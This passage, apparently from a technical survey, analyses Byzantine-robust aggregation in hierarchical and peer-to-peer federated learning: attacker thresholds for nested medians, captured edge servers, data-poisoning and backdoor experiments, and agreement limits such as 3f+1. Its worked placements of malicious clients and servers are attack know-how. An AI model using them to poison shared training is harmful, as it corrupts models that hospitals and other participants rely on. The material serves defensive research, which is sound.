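Suppose 81 clients form nine groups of nine, and every aggregator takes the coordinate-wise median. Five malicious clients are a majority of their group and can set its median to any value. Five such groups are a majority of the cloud aggregator's inputs and can do the same to the global model. An attacker therefore needs 5 × 5 = 25 clients, or 31% of the total. If a single server took the median of all 81 updates, the attacker would need 41.

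The same reasoning works for any number of levels. If each aggregator at level i has mᵢ inputs, an odd number, the attacker must control (mᵢ + 1)/2 of them. With L levels, the smallest share of clients that can control the global model is the product

(m₁ + 1)/(2m₁) × (m₂ + 1)/(2m₂) × … × (m_L + 1)/(2m_L)

Each factor approaches one half as the groups grow, so the share approaches 2^−L. With nine inputs at every aggregator, the numbers are:

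| Levels of medians | Clients | Attackers needed | Share | Limit for large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 50% |
| 2 | 81 | 25 | 31% | 25% |
| 3 | 729 | 125 | 17% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 6,561 | 625 | 9.5% | 6.25% |

Adding levels lowers the threshold even if the number of clients stays the same. In a hierarchy of 81 clients with four levels and three inputs per aggregator, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 attackers are enough to make the hierarchy fail. Other rules combine in the same way. If the edge rule fails when a share α of its clients is malicious, and the cloud rule fails when a share β of the edge servers is compromised, the hierarchy can fail when a share αβ of all clients is malicious.

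Unequal groups reduce the number of attackers needed even further. Suppose five of the nine groups have five clients each and the other four have 14. If the cloud counts every group equally, 15 attackers are enough, three in each small group. Weighting the cloud's median by group size raises the number to 24, but the cloud then depends on edge servers to report group sizes truthfully.

A minority of clients can also determine the result when every client is honest. If 81 clients are split into nine groups of nine, and 25 of them, five in each of five groups, favour a parameter value of 1 while the other 56 favour 0, the average is 0.31 and the median of all clients is 0, but the median of the group medians is 1.

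Below the threshold, the errors of the two levels add up. Let W be the average variance of honest updates within a group and B the variance between the averages of the honest groups. If the edge rule has the robustness coefficient κ₁ and the cloud rule κ₂, the triangle inequality limits the distance between the final result and the honest average to

√(κ₁W) + √κ₂ · (√B + √(κ₁W))

The edge error appears twice because it shifts the groups' results and also widens the spread among the values the cloud rule receives. For example, trimmed means that drop two values at each end can withstand any eight attackers, because defeating them takes at least nine, with three in each of three groups. If W and B are both 1, the bound is 7.0, compared with about 1.3 for a single trimmed mean over all 81 updates that can also withstand eight attackers.

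### Filtering at only one level

A hierarchy can also combine a robust aggregation rule at one level with the plain mean at the other. For the same nine groups of nine, the smallest successful attacks are:

| Edge rule | Cloud rule | Attackers needed | Where they must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Median | 25 | Five in each of five groups |
| Median | Mean | 5 | All in one group |
| Mean | Median | 5 | One in each of five groups |
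| Mean | Mean | 1 | Anywhere |

If the edge aggregators use a mean, a single attacker controls its group's result, so five attackers in different groups defeat the cloud's median. If the cloud uses the mean instead, one group with a malicious majority is enough to control the global model.

Both one-sided designs fail at five attackers here only because the number of groups equals their size. With 20 groups of five clients, filtering only at the edge fails at three attackers and filtering only at the cloud at ten. (With an even number of inputs, half is enough, since the median averages the two middle values.)

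The two designs also differ in how easily an attack succeeds by chance. If five of the 81 clients are malicious and their positions are random, they fall into five different groups 29% of the time and into the same group about once in 22,600 times. Ten randomly placed attackers reach at least five groups more than 98% of the time, so a hierarchy that averages at the edge is vulnerable even to attackers who know nothing about the groups.

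### Deliberate and random placement

When both levels use medians, 25 attackers among 81 clients can control the cloud's median only by forming majorities of exactly five in five of the nine groups. There are 126 ways to choose the five groups and 126 ways to choose five of the nine clients in each, which makes 126⁶, or about 4.0 × 10¹², successful arrangements. There are about 5.26 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 25 clients out of 81, so randomly placed attackers succeed with a probability of 7.6 in a billion. Each group has a 9.7% chance of a malicious majority, so on average the attackers control fewer than one of the nine groups.

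The two-level median can fail with 25 malicious clients or withstand 56, which is 69% of all clients, depending on how they are distributed among the groups. It withstands 56 when they fill four groups and hold four of the nine places in each of the others. The cloud's median then stays within the honest range, whereas a single median over all clients would fail.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Resilient Federated Learning in CyberEdge Networks* that multi-level designs significantly strengthen robustness against Byzantine failures. The calculations above support this only for some placements, and in the worst case each level lowers the threshold.

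Random groups can filter out attackers effectively when several machines repeat the same computation. In *DETOX*, Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019) consider a data centre whose server owns all the data. The server divides the machines into random groups and gives every machine in a group the same examples. Honest machines in a group then return identical gradients, so the server can take a majority vote. If 10% of the machines are malicious, the probability of a malicious majority is about 2.8% in a group of three and 0.9% in a group of five. They prove that the expected number of groups with a malicious majority falls exponentially with group size.

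The remaining steps resemble a hierarchy that filters only at the top. The server averages the votes in larger groups and applies a robust aggregation rule to the averages. This is safe because the vote has already removed most of the malicious gradients. However, each machine in a voting group of five computes five times as many gradients. Federated clients can't use this method without sharing data, because honest clients with different data return different gradients.

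The guarantee also holds only if the attacker chooses machines without regard to the groups. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *ByzShield*, assume instead that the attacker knows which machine has which task and picks the machines that will do the most damage. They limit the damage from any such choice by assigning tasks according to an expander graph, a network without isolated clusters.

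The stronger assumption suits hierarchies based on location. If clients join the nearest edge server, attackers who can choose where to put their devices can choose their groups. Such groups also stay the same from round to round, so an unlucky arrangement persists.

### Averaging reduces differences but spreads contamination

Using the plain mean at the edge can also make honest inputs more alike before they reach the cloud. With a robust aggregation rule at the cloud, it performs the same calculation as bucketing, which averages small random groups before filtering. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that averaging groups of s clients reduces the expected squared distance between honest inputs by a factor of s. However, the share of contaminated inputs can grow by the same factor.

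If half of the honest clients send −1 and the other half send 1, the median of the individual updates is usually −1 or 1, although the average is 0. The average of nine random clients is typically only about a third away from 0, so the median of nine such averages is much closer to 0. But four attackers, 5% of the 81 clients, can contaminate four of the nine averages, or 44%, and a fifth attacker can give them control of the median.

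Karimireddy and colleagues therefore choose the group size s by dividing the largest share of attackers that the rule tolerates by the expected share and rounding down. If 5% of clients are malicious and the rule tolerates almost half, groups can have up to nine members. With Krum, for which their proof allows less than a quarter, groups can have at most four.

The reduction in variance holds only on average over random groupings. Allouah and colleagues point out that a single draw may put similar clients together and leave the group averages far apart. Attackers can do the most damage in those rounds. Bucketing draws new groups every round, so a bad draw lasts only one round. In a regional hierarchy the groups are fixed and similar clients are often neighbours, so averaging may never reduce the differences between groups.

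### When an honest region looks like an attack

Averaging can even make an honest region stand out more. Suppose individual updates have a standard deviation of 1, and the true average for one region's clients differs from everyone else's by 1. One client's update is not unusual, but the average of nine has a standard deviation of only a third, so the region's report is three standard deviations from the others. A robust aggregation rule at the cloud will tend to ignore it in every round, because the region's data stay different. The cloud can't distinguish such a region from a malicious edge server that sends the same numbers.

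How operators group clients determines whether the edge servers or the cloud has the harder filtering task. With groups of equal size, total heterogeneity is the sum of the variation within groups and the variation between them. If every group has a similar mix of data, the cloud's task is easier and, as Liu and colleagues found, fewer exchanges with the cloud are needed, but each edge server has to filter updates from very different clients. Grouping similar clients together has the opposite effect.

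*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) uses groups of similar clients and filters only at the edge. It builds on FLTrust, where the server collects a small, clean dataset and computes its own update from it. The server then weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches this reference and ignores updates that point the opposite way. A single reference can be misleading if clients differ widely, so FoggyTrust gives each edge server clean data from its own region. The cloud takes a plain average, so it does not discard unusual regions.

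The main test had ten groups of ten clients, and half of each client's images came from its group's main class. Twenty of the 100 clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Against Krum | 32.1% | 48.4% |
| Against the trimmed mean | 32.6% | 51.7% |
| Label flipping | 52.8% | 50.0% |

In label flipping, attackers train on wrong labels, which produces plausible updates. Rassou and Gonzalez attribute the weaker result to the small groups, since ten clients can tolerate fewer misjudged trust scores than 100 can.

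FoggyTrust had more clean data in this comparison, with 100 examples on each of its ten edge servers, while FLTrust had 100 in total. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among the ten edge servers, FoggyTrust's accuracy on handwritten digits without an attack fell from 96% to 79%, compared with 95% for FLTrust. Part of FoggyTrust's advantage may therefore come from the additional clean data.

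Real regions were also less uniform than the artificial groups. Rassou and Gonzalez used wildlife photographs from three African landscapes, with ten clients in each. Under the attack on the trimmed mean, accuracy fell from 64% to 43% with FLTrust and from 65% to 60% with FoggyTrust. Plain federated averaging had the highest accuracy, with and without attacks. Light, weather and camera position vary within each landscape, which may have made the trust scores unreliable.

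### Tests with malicious clients

In *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning*, Alqattan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested hierarchies with no robust aggregation rule at any level. Their three-level system had 100 clients, 20 regional edge servers with five clients each, and a cloud server. The four-level system added four edge servers between the regional servers and the cloud.

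When ten clients assigned random labels to their data, the error rate on handwritten digits rose by only 0.2%. When ten clients reversed the signs of their models, the hierarchies lost less accuracy than a system with one server. Alqattan and colleagues conclude that multi-level averaging smooths out the effect of outliers. However, none of these attackers scaled up its update, and a single client can overturn a plain mean by sending a large enough update. The tests therefore show that these particular attacks were weak against averaging. Even with medians at every level, the worst-case threshold would be 50 clients for one server, 30 for the three-level system and 18 for the four-level one.

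A backdoor attack makes the model misclassify inputs that the attacker has chosen while it works normally on others. These attacks succeeded most often in the four-level hierarchy, less often in the three-level one and least often with a single server. The number of training rounds may explain part of the difference. The cloud aggregated 20 times in each system, but the regional servers aggregated 40 times in the three-level system and 120 times in the four-level one, which gave attackers more opportunities to contribute.

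Backdoors became even stronger when the malicious clients were in an area that two regional servers covered. A client that reports to two servers can count towards a malicious majority in both groups, so overlapping groups can almost halve the number of attackers needed.

*SHFL* (Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2024) added filters at both levels. Each edge server measures the distance between every client's model and the current global model. It drops as many of the most distant models as there are expected attackers, then picks clients at random from the rest. The random choice helps clients with somewhat unusual data take part. The cloud then gives more weight to edge models that are closer to the current global model and trained on more data, but no weight falls below a tenth of the average.

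The experiments used 100 clients, ten edge servers and attackers at random positions. Some attackers used projected gradient ascent, in which they trained their models to increase the loss and then adjusted the size of the update to avoid detection. Others flipped labels. The table gives the highest accuracy each method reached in 100 rounds. "Uneven" means that clients had different mixes of classes.

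| Data and attack | Mean, no attack | Mean | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | SHFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, uneven, 10 gradient ascent | 92% | 11% | 38% | 10% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven, 10 gradient ascent | 50% | 11% | 31% | 10% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven, 40 label flipping | 50% | 31% | 31% | 26% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, even, 30 label flipping | 52% | 49% | 31% | 48% | 41% |

SHFL was much better against gradient ascent, but in the last test it did worse than plain averaging. Tavallaie and colleagues suggest that its filter removed useful honest clients along with attackers who were doing little harm.

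Highest accuracy is a generous measure because it hides later failures. In one run on digits, Multi-Krum's accuracy dropped from 98% to 14% in round 26. The rival methods ran with a single server, so the tests do not separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of the new filters.

Random placement also made the attackers' task harder. With 40 attackers among 100 clients, only about 1.5 of the ten groups have a malicious majority on average. An attacker who chose the positions would need only 36 malicious clients to form a majority in six groups.

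The cloud can also give too much weight to edge servers with malicious clients. In the first round of one run, the two affected servers received weights of 1.70 and 1.72, about twice those of the others, and their weights fell to the minimum only in the third round. The formula divides by each edge model's distance from the old global model, so a model that has hardly changed gets a very large weight. Attackers could exploit this by returning the global model almost unaltered, which would slow training without looking suspicious.

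### Captured edge servers

FoggyTrust and SHFL rely on honest edge servers. A captured edge server can replace its group's entire contribution, even if all its clients are honest and it was supposed to use a robust aggregation rule. In the example with 81 clients and two levels of medians, each captured server takes the place of five malicious clients. An attacker can therefore control the global model with five captured servers, or with two captured servers and 15 well-placed clients. If the cloud takes a plain mean, an attacker can control the global model with one captured server.

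An edge server also controls what its clients receive. It can send different models to different clients, or send them all the same harmful model. A robust aggregation rule at the cloud may protect the other groups, but the clients of the compromised server still train on false models, and the other groups no longer benefit from their data. If the cloud signed its global model, clients could detect a forged copy. The signature would not protect the edge rounds between global updates, because the edge server computes those results itself. Clients within reach of several edge servers could compare the models they receive from each, as in Fed-MS.

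Alqattan and colleagues tested captured regional servers that reversed the signs of their models before sending them to the cloud. With ten of the 20 servers captured, the error rate rose by at most 0.4% on the simpler datasets in the three-level system and by 3% to 4% on CIFAR-10. These increases are surprisingly small, because if ten servers send a model and ten equally weighted ones send its negative, the average is zero and the model is useless. The groups had unequal data, which could prevent exact cancellation, but multi-level averaging alone does not explain such a small loss.

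Joo, Hong and Shin (2026), in *TIERSECAGG*, limit what a compromised edge server can do by restricting its report to a vote. For every parameter, each client sends only the sign of its gradient, +1 or −1. Each edge server reports its group's majority sign, and the cloud takes the sign of the sum of these reports, weighted by group size. The edge servers also exchange masked pieces of their reports. This hides individual reports from the cloud and exposes inconsistent pieces, provided fewer than a quarter of the edge servers are malicious.

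A captured server can still submit a false majority in the correct form without the protocol detecting it, but this changes the total by at most twice the size of its group. With ten groups of three clients, two captured servers can shift the total by at most 12. They can't overturn a vote of eight groups to two, where the total is 18, but they can affect closer votes.

Joo and colleagues simulated this arrangement on motion-sensor data. Accuracy was 91.6% without an attack, 92.3% when two edge servers reversed their votes and 90.1% when three did. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. When three servers sent inconsistent pieces instead, accuracy fell to 18.9%, because the protocol detected the inconsistency and abandoned every round. Without the check, accuracy under the same attack was 90.1%, so the check reduced accuracy more than the attack itself did. Joo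 and colleagues propose a slower procedure that identifies and excludes the responsible servers, but they did not use it in this experiment.

The number of groups affects how many captured servers the protocol can withstand. With 30 clients, it can withstand no captured servers with three groups of ten, one with six groups of five, and two with ten groups of three. In all three arrangements, 12 well-placed malicious clients are enough to form a majority in a majority of the groups, compared with 16 in a single vote.

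The cloud remains a single point of failure in all these systems. Alqattan and colleagues assume that nobody compromises it, and Joo and colleagues assume that it follows the protocol, although it may try to learn private information. In principle, an operator could replicate the cloud and treat the edge servers as the replicas' clients. To tolerate one malicious replica and one malicious edge server, ByzSGD would need at least five cloud replicas and four edge servers.

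## Fully connected peers and the one-third limit

Replicated servers and hierarchies both rely on designated machines to combine updates. Without such machines, the peers must combine the updates themselves. In the simplest case, the network is fully connected, so every peer can send messages directly to every other. In most such networks, more than two thirds of the peers must be honest, whereas an honest majority is enough with one trusted server.

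Peers do not need to trust any particular machine, but they rely on three assumptions: at most f of the n peers are Byzantine, nobody can join under extra identities, and each message comes from the peer it names.

### How equivocation keeps honest peers apart

Without a server to send everyone the same model, peers have to make their own models converge, and a Byzantine peer can hinder this by sending different values to different peers (equivocating). Suppose three honest peers hold 0, 0.4 and 1 for some parameter, and each takes the trimmed mean of the four values it has, dropping the highest and the lowest. A Byzantine fourth peer sends −100 to the peer at 0, which computes 0.2, and +100 to the peer at 1, which computes 0.7. The gap between these two peers still shrinks from 1 to 0.5. With four peers and this rule, the gap between the highest and lowest honest values at least halves in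 every round, whatever the attacker sends.

With three peers, the gap between the honest peers' values may never shrink. Alice holds 0, Bob holds 1, and Carol is Byzantine. Carol sends 0 to Alice and 1 to Bob. If both take the median, Alice sees 0, 0 and 1 and stays at 0, while Bob sees 0, 1 and 1 and stays at 1. Carol can repeat this every round, so neither value changes.

If Alice asks Bob what Carol told him, Bob will answer that Carol sent 1. Alice then knows that either Bob or Carol is lying, but not which. If Bob is the liar, Alice and Carol are honest and both hold 0, so Alice must output 0. By the same reasoning, Bob must output 1.

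Asking further questions does not help either. Roughgarden (2021) explains the standard proof in *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3*, and a variant of it covers averaging. Suppose some program lets three peers agree despite one Byzantine peer, and we run it on six machines in a ring. Around the ring are Alice, Bob and Carol, which start from 0, followed by a second Alice, Bob and Carol, which start from 1. Each machine communicates only with its two neighbours, which have the names it expects.

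The Bob and Carol that start from 0 cannot distinguish the ring from a normal run in which Alice is Byzantine and imitates the other four machines, so they must output 0. For the same reason, the Alice and Bob that start from 1 must output 1. But the Carol that starts from 0 is next to the Alice that starts from 1, and this pair cannot distinguish the ring from a run in which Bob is Byzantine. Their outputs must therefore be close together, but Carol outputs 0 and Alice outputs 1, so no such program exists.

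If each character stands for a group of up to f peers, the same argument rules out every network with n ≤ 3f. Computer scientists had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one being faulty, until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) disproved it. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) extended the bound to approximate agreement, where honest peers only need to end up close together. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) generalised the bound to networks where peers can reach only some of the others.

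### What signatures and time limits restore

The proof does not hold if peers sign their messages, because a Byzantine peer can no longer imitate the others. Signatures also expose equivocation. Without signatures, Alice knows that her message came from Carol but cannot prove it to Bob. If Carol signs both versions, Alice and Bob can compare them and see that she sent both.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that generals who exchange unsigned messages can reach agreement only if more than two thirds of them are loyal, whereas signed messages allow agreement with any number of traitors. Learning still requires an honest majority even with signed messages, because a Byzantine peer can send the same harmful vector to everyone, and the others then have to filter it out.

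Signatures lower the requirement to 2f + 1 peers only if message delays have a known limit. Suppose there is no limit, and messages between Alice and Bob are slow. Alice hears only from Carol, who claims to hold 0. Bob may be Byzantine and silent, so Alice cannot wait for him and must output 0. Bob also hears only from Carol, who tells him she holds 1, so he must output 1 for the same reason. Carol signed both messages, but Alice and Bob see the contradiction only after they have decided.

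| Message delays | Signatures | Peers needed to tolerate f Byzantine ones |
|---|---|---|
| Known limit | No | 3f + 1 |
| Known limit | Yes | 2f + 1 |
| No limit | Yes or no | 3f + 1 |

When delays are unlimited, peers also cannot be guaranteed to agree exactly. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that every consensus protocol may then run forever, even if only one machine is faulty. Peers can still agree approximately.

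Reliable broadcast prevents equivocation without signatures, provided n is at least 3f + 1. Gabriel Bracha published the classical version in 1987:

1. The sender sends its vector to all peers.
2. Each peer forwards the first version it receives to everyone.
3. When a peer has received the same version from more than (n + f)/2 peers, it announces that it is ready to accept that version. It also does so once f + 1 peers have announced the same.
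4. It accepts the version after 2f + 1 such announcements.

With four peers, one of them Byzantine, a version needs forwarded copies from three peers to pass. Any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of whom is honest and forwarded only one version, so two versions cannot both pass. The announcements ensure that if one honest peer accepts a version, every other honest peer eventually does too.

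The Byzantine peer can still choose a harmful vector, but all peers that receive its vector receive the same one. This protection requires much more communication. When ten peers forward whole vectors, they send each vector 99 times instead of nine, not counting any announcements.

### Averaging agreement

What kind of agreement does learning need? El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, answer with a problem they call averaging agreement. Each of the h = n − f honest peers starts with a vector. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two of these vectors. A deterministic algorithm solves C-averaging agreement if, for any whole number N, it meets two conditions:

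- The largest distance between honest outputs is at most Δ/2^N.
- The average honest output is within CΔ of the average honest input.

The peers can make N arbitrarily large by running more rounds, while the constant C limits how far attackers can shift the result. For randomised algorithms, the definition bounds the expected squares of these distances.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to collaborative learning. They measure heterogeneity by K, the largest difference between two honest peers' gradients at the same parameters. K is a more cautious measure than ζ, since a single unusual peer can determine it. In C-collaborative learning, honest models end up within any chosen distance δ of one another, and the length of the average gradient at their average is at most (1 + δ)CK. (Both bounds are on expected squares.)

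To turn an averaging algorithm into a learning algorithm, peers start from the same random parameters and repeat the following steps:

1. Each peer computes a gradient at its own model, on batches that grow during training.
2. The peers run averaging agreement on the gradients, with N rising as the logarithm of the step number.
3. Each peer updates its model with the gradient it obtained.
4. The peers run averaging agreement on their models with N = 1, which at least halves the differences between them.

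If all peers draw on the same data distribution, they can skip step 2.

Conversely, a learning algorithm can compute averages. If each peer j has a vector xⱼ and the loss ½‖θ − xⱼ‖², the average loss is lowest at the average of the vectors, so peers that train on these losses solve averaging agreement. Any limit on averaging agreement, including the one-third limit, therefore also applies to learning.

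The equivalence also limits accuracy. If messages can be delayed arbitrarily long and each peer waits for n − f messages, no algorithm can have a C below 2f/h. For example, suppose one honest peer holds 0, two hold 1, and a Byzantine peer claims to hold 0. If one of the peers holding 1 is slow, the peer holding 0 sees two zeros and a single 1. The 1 might come from an attacker and the missing peer might hold 0, so it must output 0. The others must then move close to 0, although the honest average is two thirds. The bound has a factor of 2 because one honest value arrives late and another looks malicious. If delays have a known limit, no honest value arrives late and the lower bound falls to f/h.

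### Two algorithms and what they cost

One of the paper's two algorithms repeats minimum-diameter averaging, the rule that ByzSGD's servers use on gradients. If each peer waits for n − f vectors, one round multiplies the largest distance between honest peers' vectors by at most 4f/(n − 2f). With one Byzantine peer among ten, this distance at least halves each round. With one among six, the factor is 1, so the vectors may not get any closer.

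An attacker can almost achieve this worst case. Suppose five honest peers hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The attacker delays one of the 1s on its way to the peers at −1 and sends them −1.99. The tightest group of four is then −1.99, −1, −1 and 0, which average −0.9975. The attacker does the reverse to the peers at 1, so both groups of peers hardly move. The algorithm therefore needs at least 6f + 1 peers.

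The other algorithm combines reliable broadcast with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and needs only 3f + 1 peers, the fewest possible. Peers also report whose vectors they have received, and wait until enough of these reports match what they have received. Any two honest peers then have at least n − f vectors in common. For each parameter, one round of trimming and averaging reduces the gap between honest peers to at most f/(n − 2f) of its previous size, which is one half for four peers with one attacker and three quarters for ten peers with three attackers.

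Tolerating more attackers weakens the accuracy guarantee. For a single parameter, the trimmed mean differs from the honest peers' average by at most 2f/h times the range of their values. But different peers may hold the extreme values of different parameters, so the errors add up across parameters, and the proven constant is 4f/√h. The table compares it with the constant for minimum-diameter averaging, calculated from the paper's formula.

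| Peers | Byzantine | Lower limit for any algorithm | Minimum-diameter averaging | Reliable broadcast and trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.67 | No guarantee | 2.31 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 4.22 |

Minimum-diameter averaging comes within a factor of about 1.5 of the limit when attackers are very rare, but not when the number of peers is near the method's threshold of 6f + 1. For a fixed share of attackers, the trimmed mean's constant gets worse as the network grows. With a constant above 1, the result can be farther from the honest average than any two honest vectors are from each other.

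El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured speed on ten machines with settings for one Byzantine peer. The baseline was a network of peers that averaged everything they received. Minimum-diameter averaging was at most 1.7 times as slow as this baseline when the peers assumed identical data distributions, and the slowdown almost tripled in the version for differing data. Reliable broadcast with the trimmed mean was slightly more than ten times as slow, and twice that for differing data. The slowdown was greatest for small models, because the baseline left much of the network's capacity unused and the extra rounds filled it. The researchers had not optimised their code.

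### Why outputs may leave the honest range

Approximate agreement traditionally requires more than closeness to the average. Outputs must lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. For one parameter, this is the range from the lowest honest value to the highest. A rule about where outputs may lie is called a validity condition.

Convex validity is much harder to satisfy in higher dimensions. Suppose three peers hold the corners of a triangle and one of them may be Byzantine. The two honest peers could be any pair, so the output must lie on all three sides, and no point does. The same problem arises in three dimensions with four peers at the corners of a triangular pyramid, because no point lies on all four faces.

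In general, a model with d parameters requires more than (d + 1)f participants, even with a trusted server. If delays have no limit, a network of peers requires more than (d + 2)f participants. ResNet-50, the image-recognition network used in the speed tests, has about 23 million parameters, so tolerating a single attacker would require more than 23 million peers.

Learning needs far fewer peers because an update just outside the hull is usually harmless. A few honest gradients span only a few of the space's millions of dimensions, so almost any error puts the output outside their hull. The update still reduces the loss if it is close enough to the honest average. Averaging agreement therefore limits the distance from this average instead, and the number of peers it needs does not depend on d.

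In *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) look for a geometric condition that practical rules can meet. They replace the hull with the minimum enclosing ball, the smallest ball that contains all honest vectors. If the triangle in the example is equilateral, its centre is a valid output because it lies inside the ball around each pair of corners.

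Cambus and colleagues argue that requiring the output to lie inside the exact ball still limits how many attackers can be tolerated in high dimensions, although they state their theorem only for at least d − 1 Byzantine clients. They therefore let the output lie in a ball with the same centre and c times the radius. Any honest majority is then enough, and their best rule achieves a c below √2, which puts its output within about 2.4 times the original radius of the honest average. Minimum-diameter averaging and the geometric median also meet the relaxed condition, with larger values of c that shrink as the proportion of attackers falls.

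These results assume a server that computes one output for everyone. If peers can sign their messages and delays are limited, they can first agree on all n vectors and then apply the same rule to them. If delays have no limit, peers may apply the rule to different vectors and still have to bring their results together. The radius also depends on the most unusual honest participant, so a single atypical hospital can make the guarantee much weaker.

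### Nearest-neighbour averaging

Unlike a server, each peer has one vector that it knows is honest, its own. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) uses this in an algorithm called MoNNA. Each peer updates its model with local momentum, sends the result to the others and waits for n − f − 1 of their models. It drops the f models farthest from its own and averages the rest with its own. With 16 peers, three of them Byzantine, a peer waits for 12 models, drops three and averages the remaining nine with its own.

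A Byzantine model passes this filter only if it is at least as close as an honest model that the peer drops. Each peer computes n − f − 1 distances and sorts them, so the method avoids the exponential running time of minimum-diameter averaging. A signed form of echo broadcast stops attackers from sending different models to different peers.

To analyse the method, Farhadkhani and colleagues define (α, λ)-reduction. If the honest peers start an exchange with vectors xᵢ and end with yᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

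(1/h) Σ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖² ≤ α · (1/h) Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

‖ȳ − x̄‖² ≤ λ · (1/h) Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

The number α measures how much of the disagreement remains, and λ measures how far attackers can shift the average. A trusted server needs only a guarantee like the one for λ, since everyone receives the same output. For peers training without momentum, the error after long training is of order λ(ζ² + σ²)/(1 − α)², where σ² is again the gradient noise.

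With at least 11f peers, one exchange per step gives α = 9.88f/(n − f) and λ = 9f/(n − f). The factor λ/(1 − α)² is about 0.11 for one attacker among 101 peers but 6,250 for one among 11 peers. The theorem holds at its threshold of 11f peers, but its bound is too loose there to be useful.

Momentum removes the σ² term in the long run, as it does with one server, but this is harder to prove for peers. Peers with different models compute different gradients, their momentum retains these differences, and the models may drift further apart. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a small enough learning rate limits the drift in both momentum and models. The error from heterogeneity remains, and its order, fζ²/n, is unavoidable.

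If peers repeat the exchange a number of times that grows with the logarithm of n, the guarantee extends to any n above 5f, but they need more gradients to reach the same error. Training with MoNNA takes far less computation than with the *Jungle* algorithm. To halve the part of the error that training can remove, a peer computes about four times as many gradients with MoNNA and 32 times as many with *Jungle*.

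The 2022 experiments used 16 peers, three of them Byzantine, on CIFAR-10 with mildly uneven data. The Byzantine models always arrived first, to imitate unfavourable delays. MoNNA nearly matched training without attackers under all four attacks, including *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires*. The *Jungle* algorithm stayed at around 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, although it computed 20 times as many gradients. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that Jungle's earlier evaluation included no attacks and that Jungle lacks local momentum. MoNNA performed well with 16 peers and one exchange per step, although the theorem would require 33 peers to tolerate three attackers in that setting.

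### What the limit means for four hospitals

Four hospitals without a server are just enough to tolerate one malicious member. Of the methods above with guarantees for unlimited delays, only reliable broadcast with the trimmed mean works with four peers. Nearest-neighbour averaging needs six peers to tolerate one attacker, and minimum-diameter averaging needs seven. If only three of the four hospitals' vectors arrive, the trimmed mean reduces to the median, so each parameter comes from a single hospital. The attacker can also shift the result by up to two thirds of the largest difference between honest hospitals, whatever algorithm the hospitals use.

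Hospitals can usually do better than this worst case. They know one another, can exchange signature keys in advance and can wait hours for a message. With signatures and a time limit, three hospitals are enough to tolerate one attacker, so a group of four could continue after one member left. Two attackers among four are still too many, even with a trusted server.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested such a federation with a trusted server, so equivocation was not a problem. The four members, Cleveland, Hungary, a US veterans' group and Switzerland, trained a simple model to predict heart disease. With one attacker, Krum and Bulyan had too few participants to work, and the trimmed mean was identical to the median.

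Averaged over all attackers and attacks, the unweighted median reached 64.4% accuracy, the geometric median 64.1% and centred clipping 65.0%, compared with 64.3% for plain averaging. Malkani repeated the training without the attacking hospital to find out why robust rules helped so little. A robust rule can block a hospital's attack, but it cannot make up for losing that hospital's honest data. For the median, losing Cleveland's honest data lowered accuracy by 19.1 percentage points, and Cleveland's attack did no further damage. For plain averaging, the missing data lowered accuracy by 8.2 points and the attack lowered it by another 7.2.

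Weighting hospitals by their number of patients can also let one hospital control the result. Cleveland has 41% of the training data and Hungary 35%, so neither controls a weighted median of all four hospitals. Without Cleveland, Hungary has 60% of the remaining data, and the weighted median equals Hungary's model. In a network of peers with unlimited delays, Cleveland's message could arrive late, and a malicious Hungary could then choose the model of any hospital that had stopped waiting for Cleveland.

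## Gossip on sparse networks and why local medians fail

A fully connected network of 100 nodes needs 4,950 links, one for each pair. Many devices cannot reach that many others. A radio sensor, for example, may only reach nearby sensors. In a sparse network, each node exchanges models with a few neighbours, and information from everyone else has to pass through them. If all nodes are honest, a simple method called gossip averaging still brings them to the overall average. Making this method robust is harder, because a neighbour whose model looks unusual may be an attacker or the only source of information from another part of the network.

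### Averaging with neighbours

In each round of gossip averaging, node i replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours' values:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The mixing weight Wᵢⱼ is positive if j is a neighbour of i or i itself, and zero otherwise. Each node's weights add up to 1, and two neighbours give each other the same weight. A common choice is Metropolis weights, where neighbours i and j give each other weight 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ)) and each node puts its remaining weight on its own value. Here dᵢ is node i's number of neighbours.

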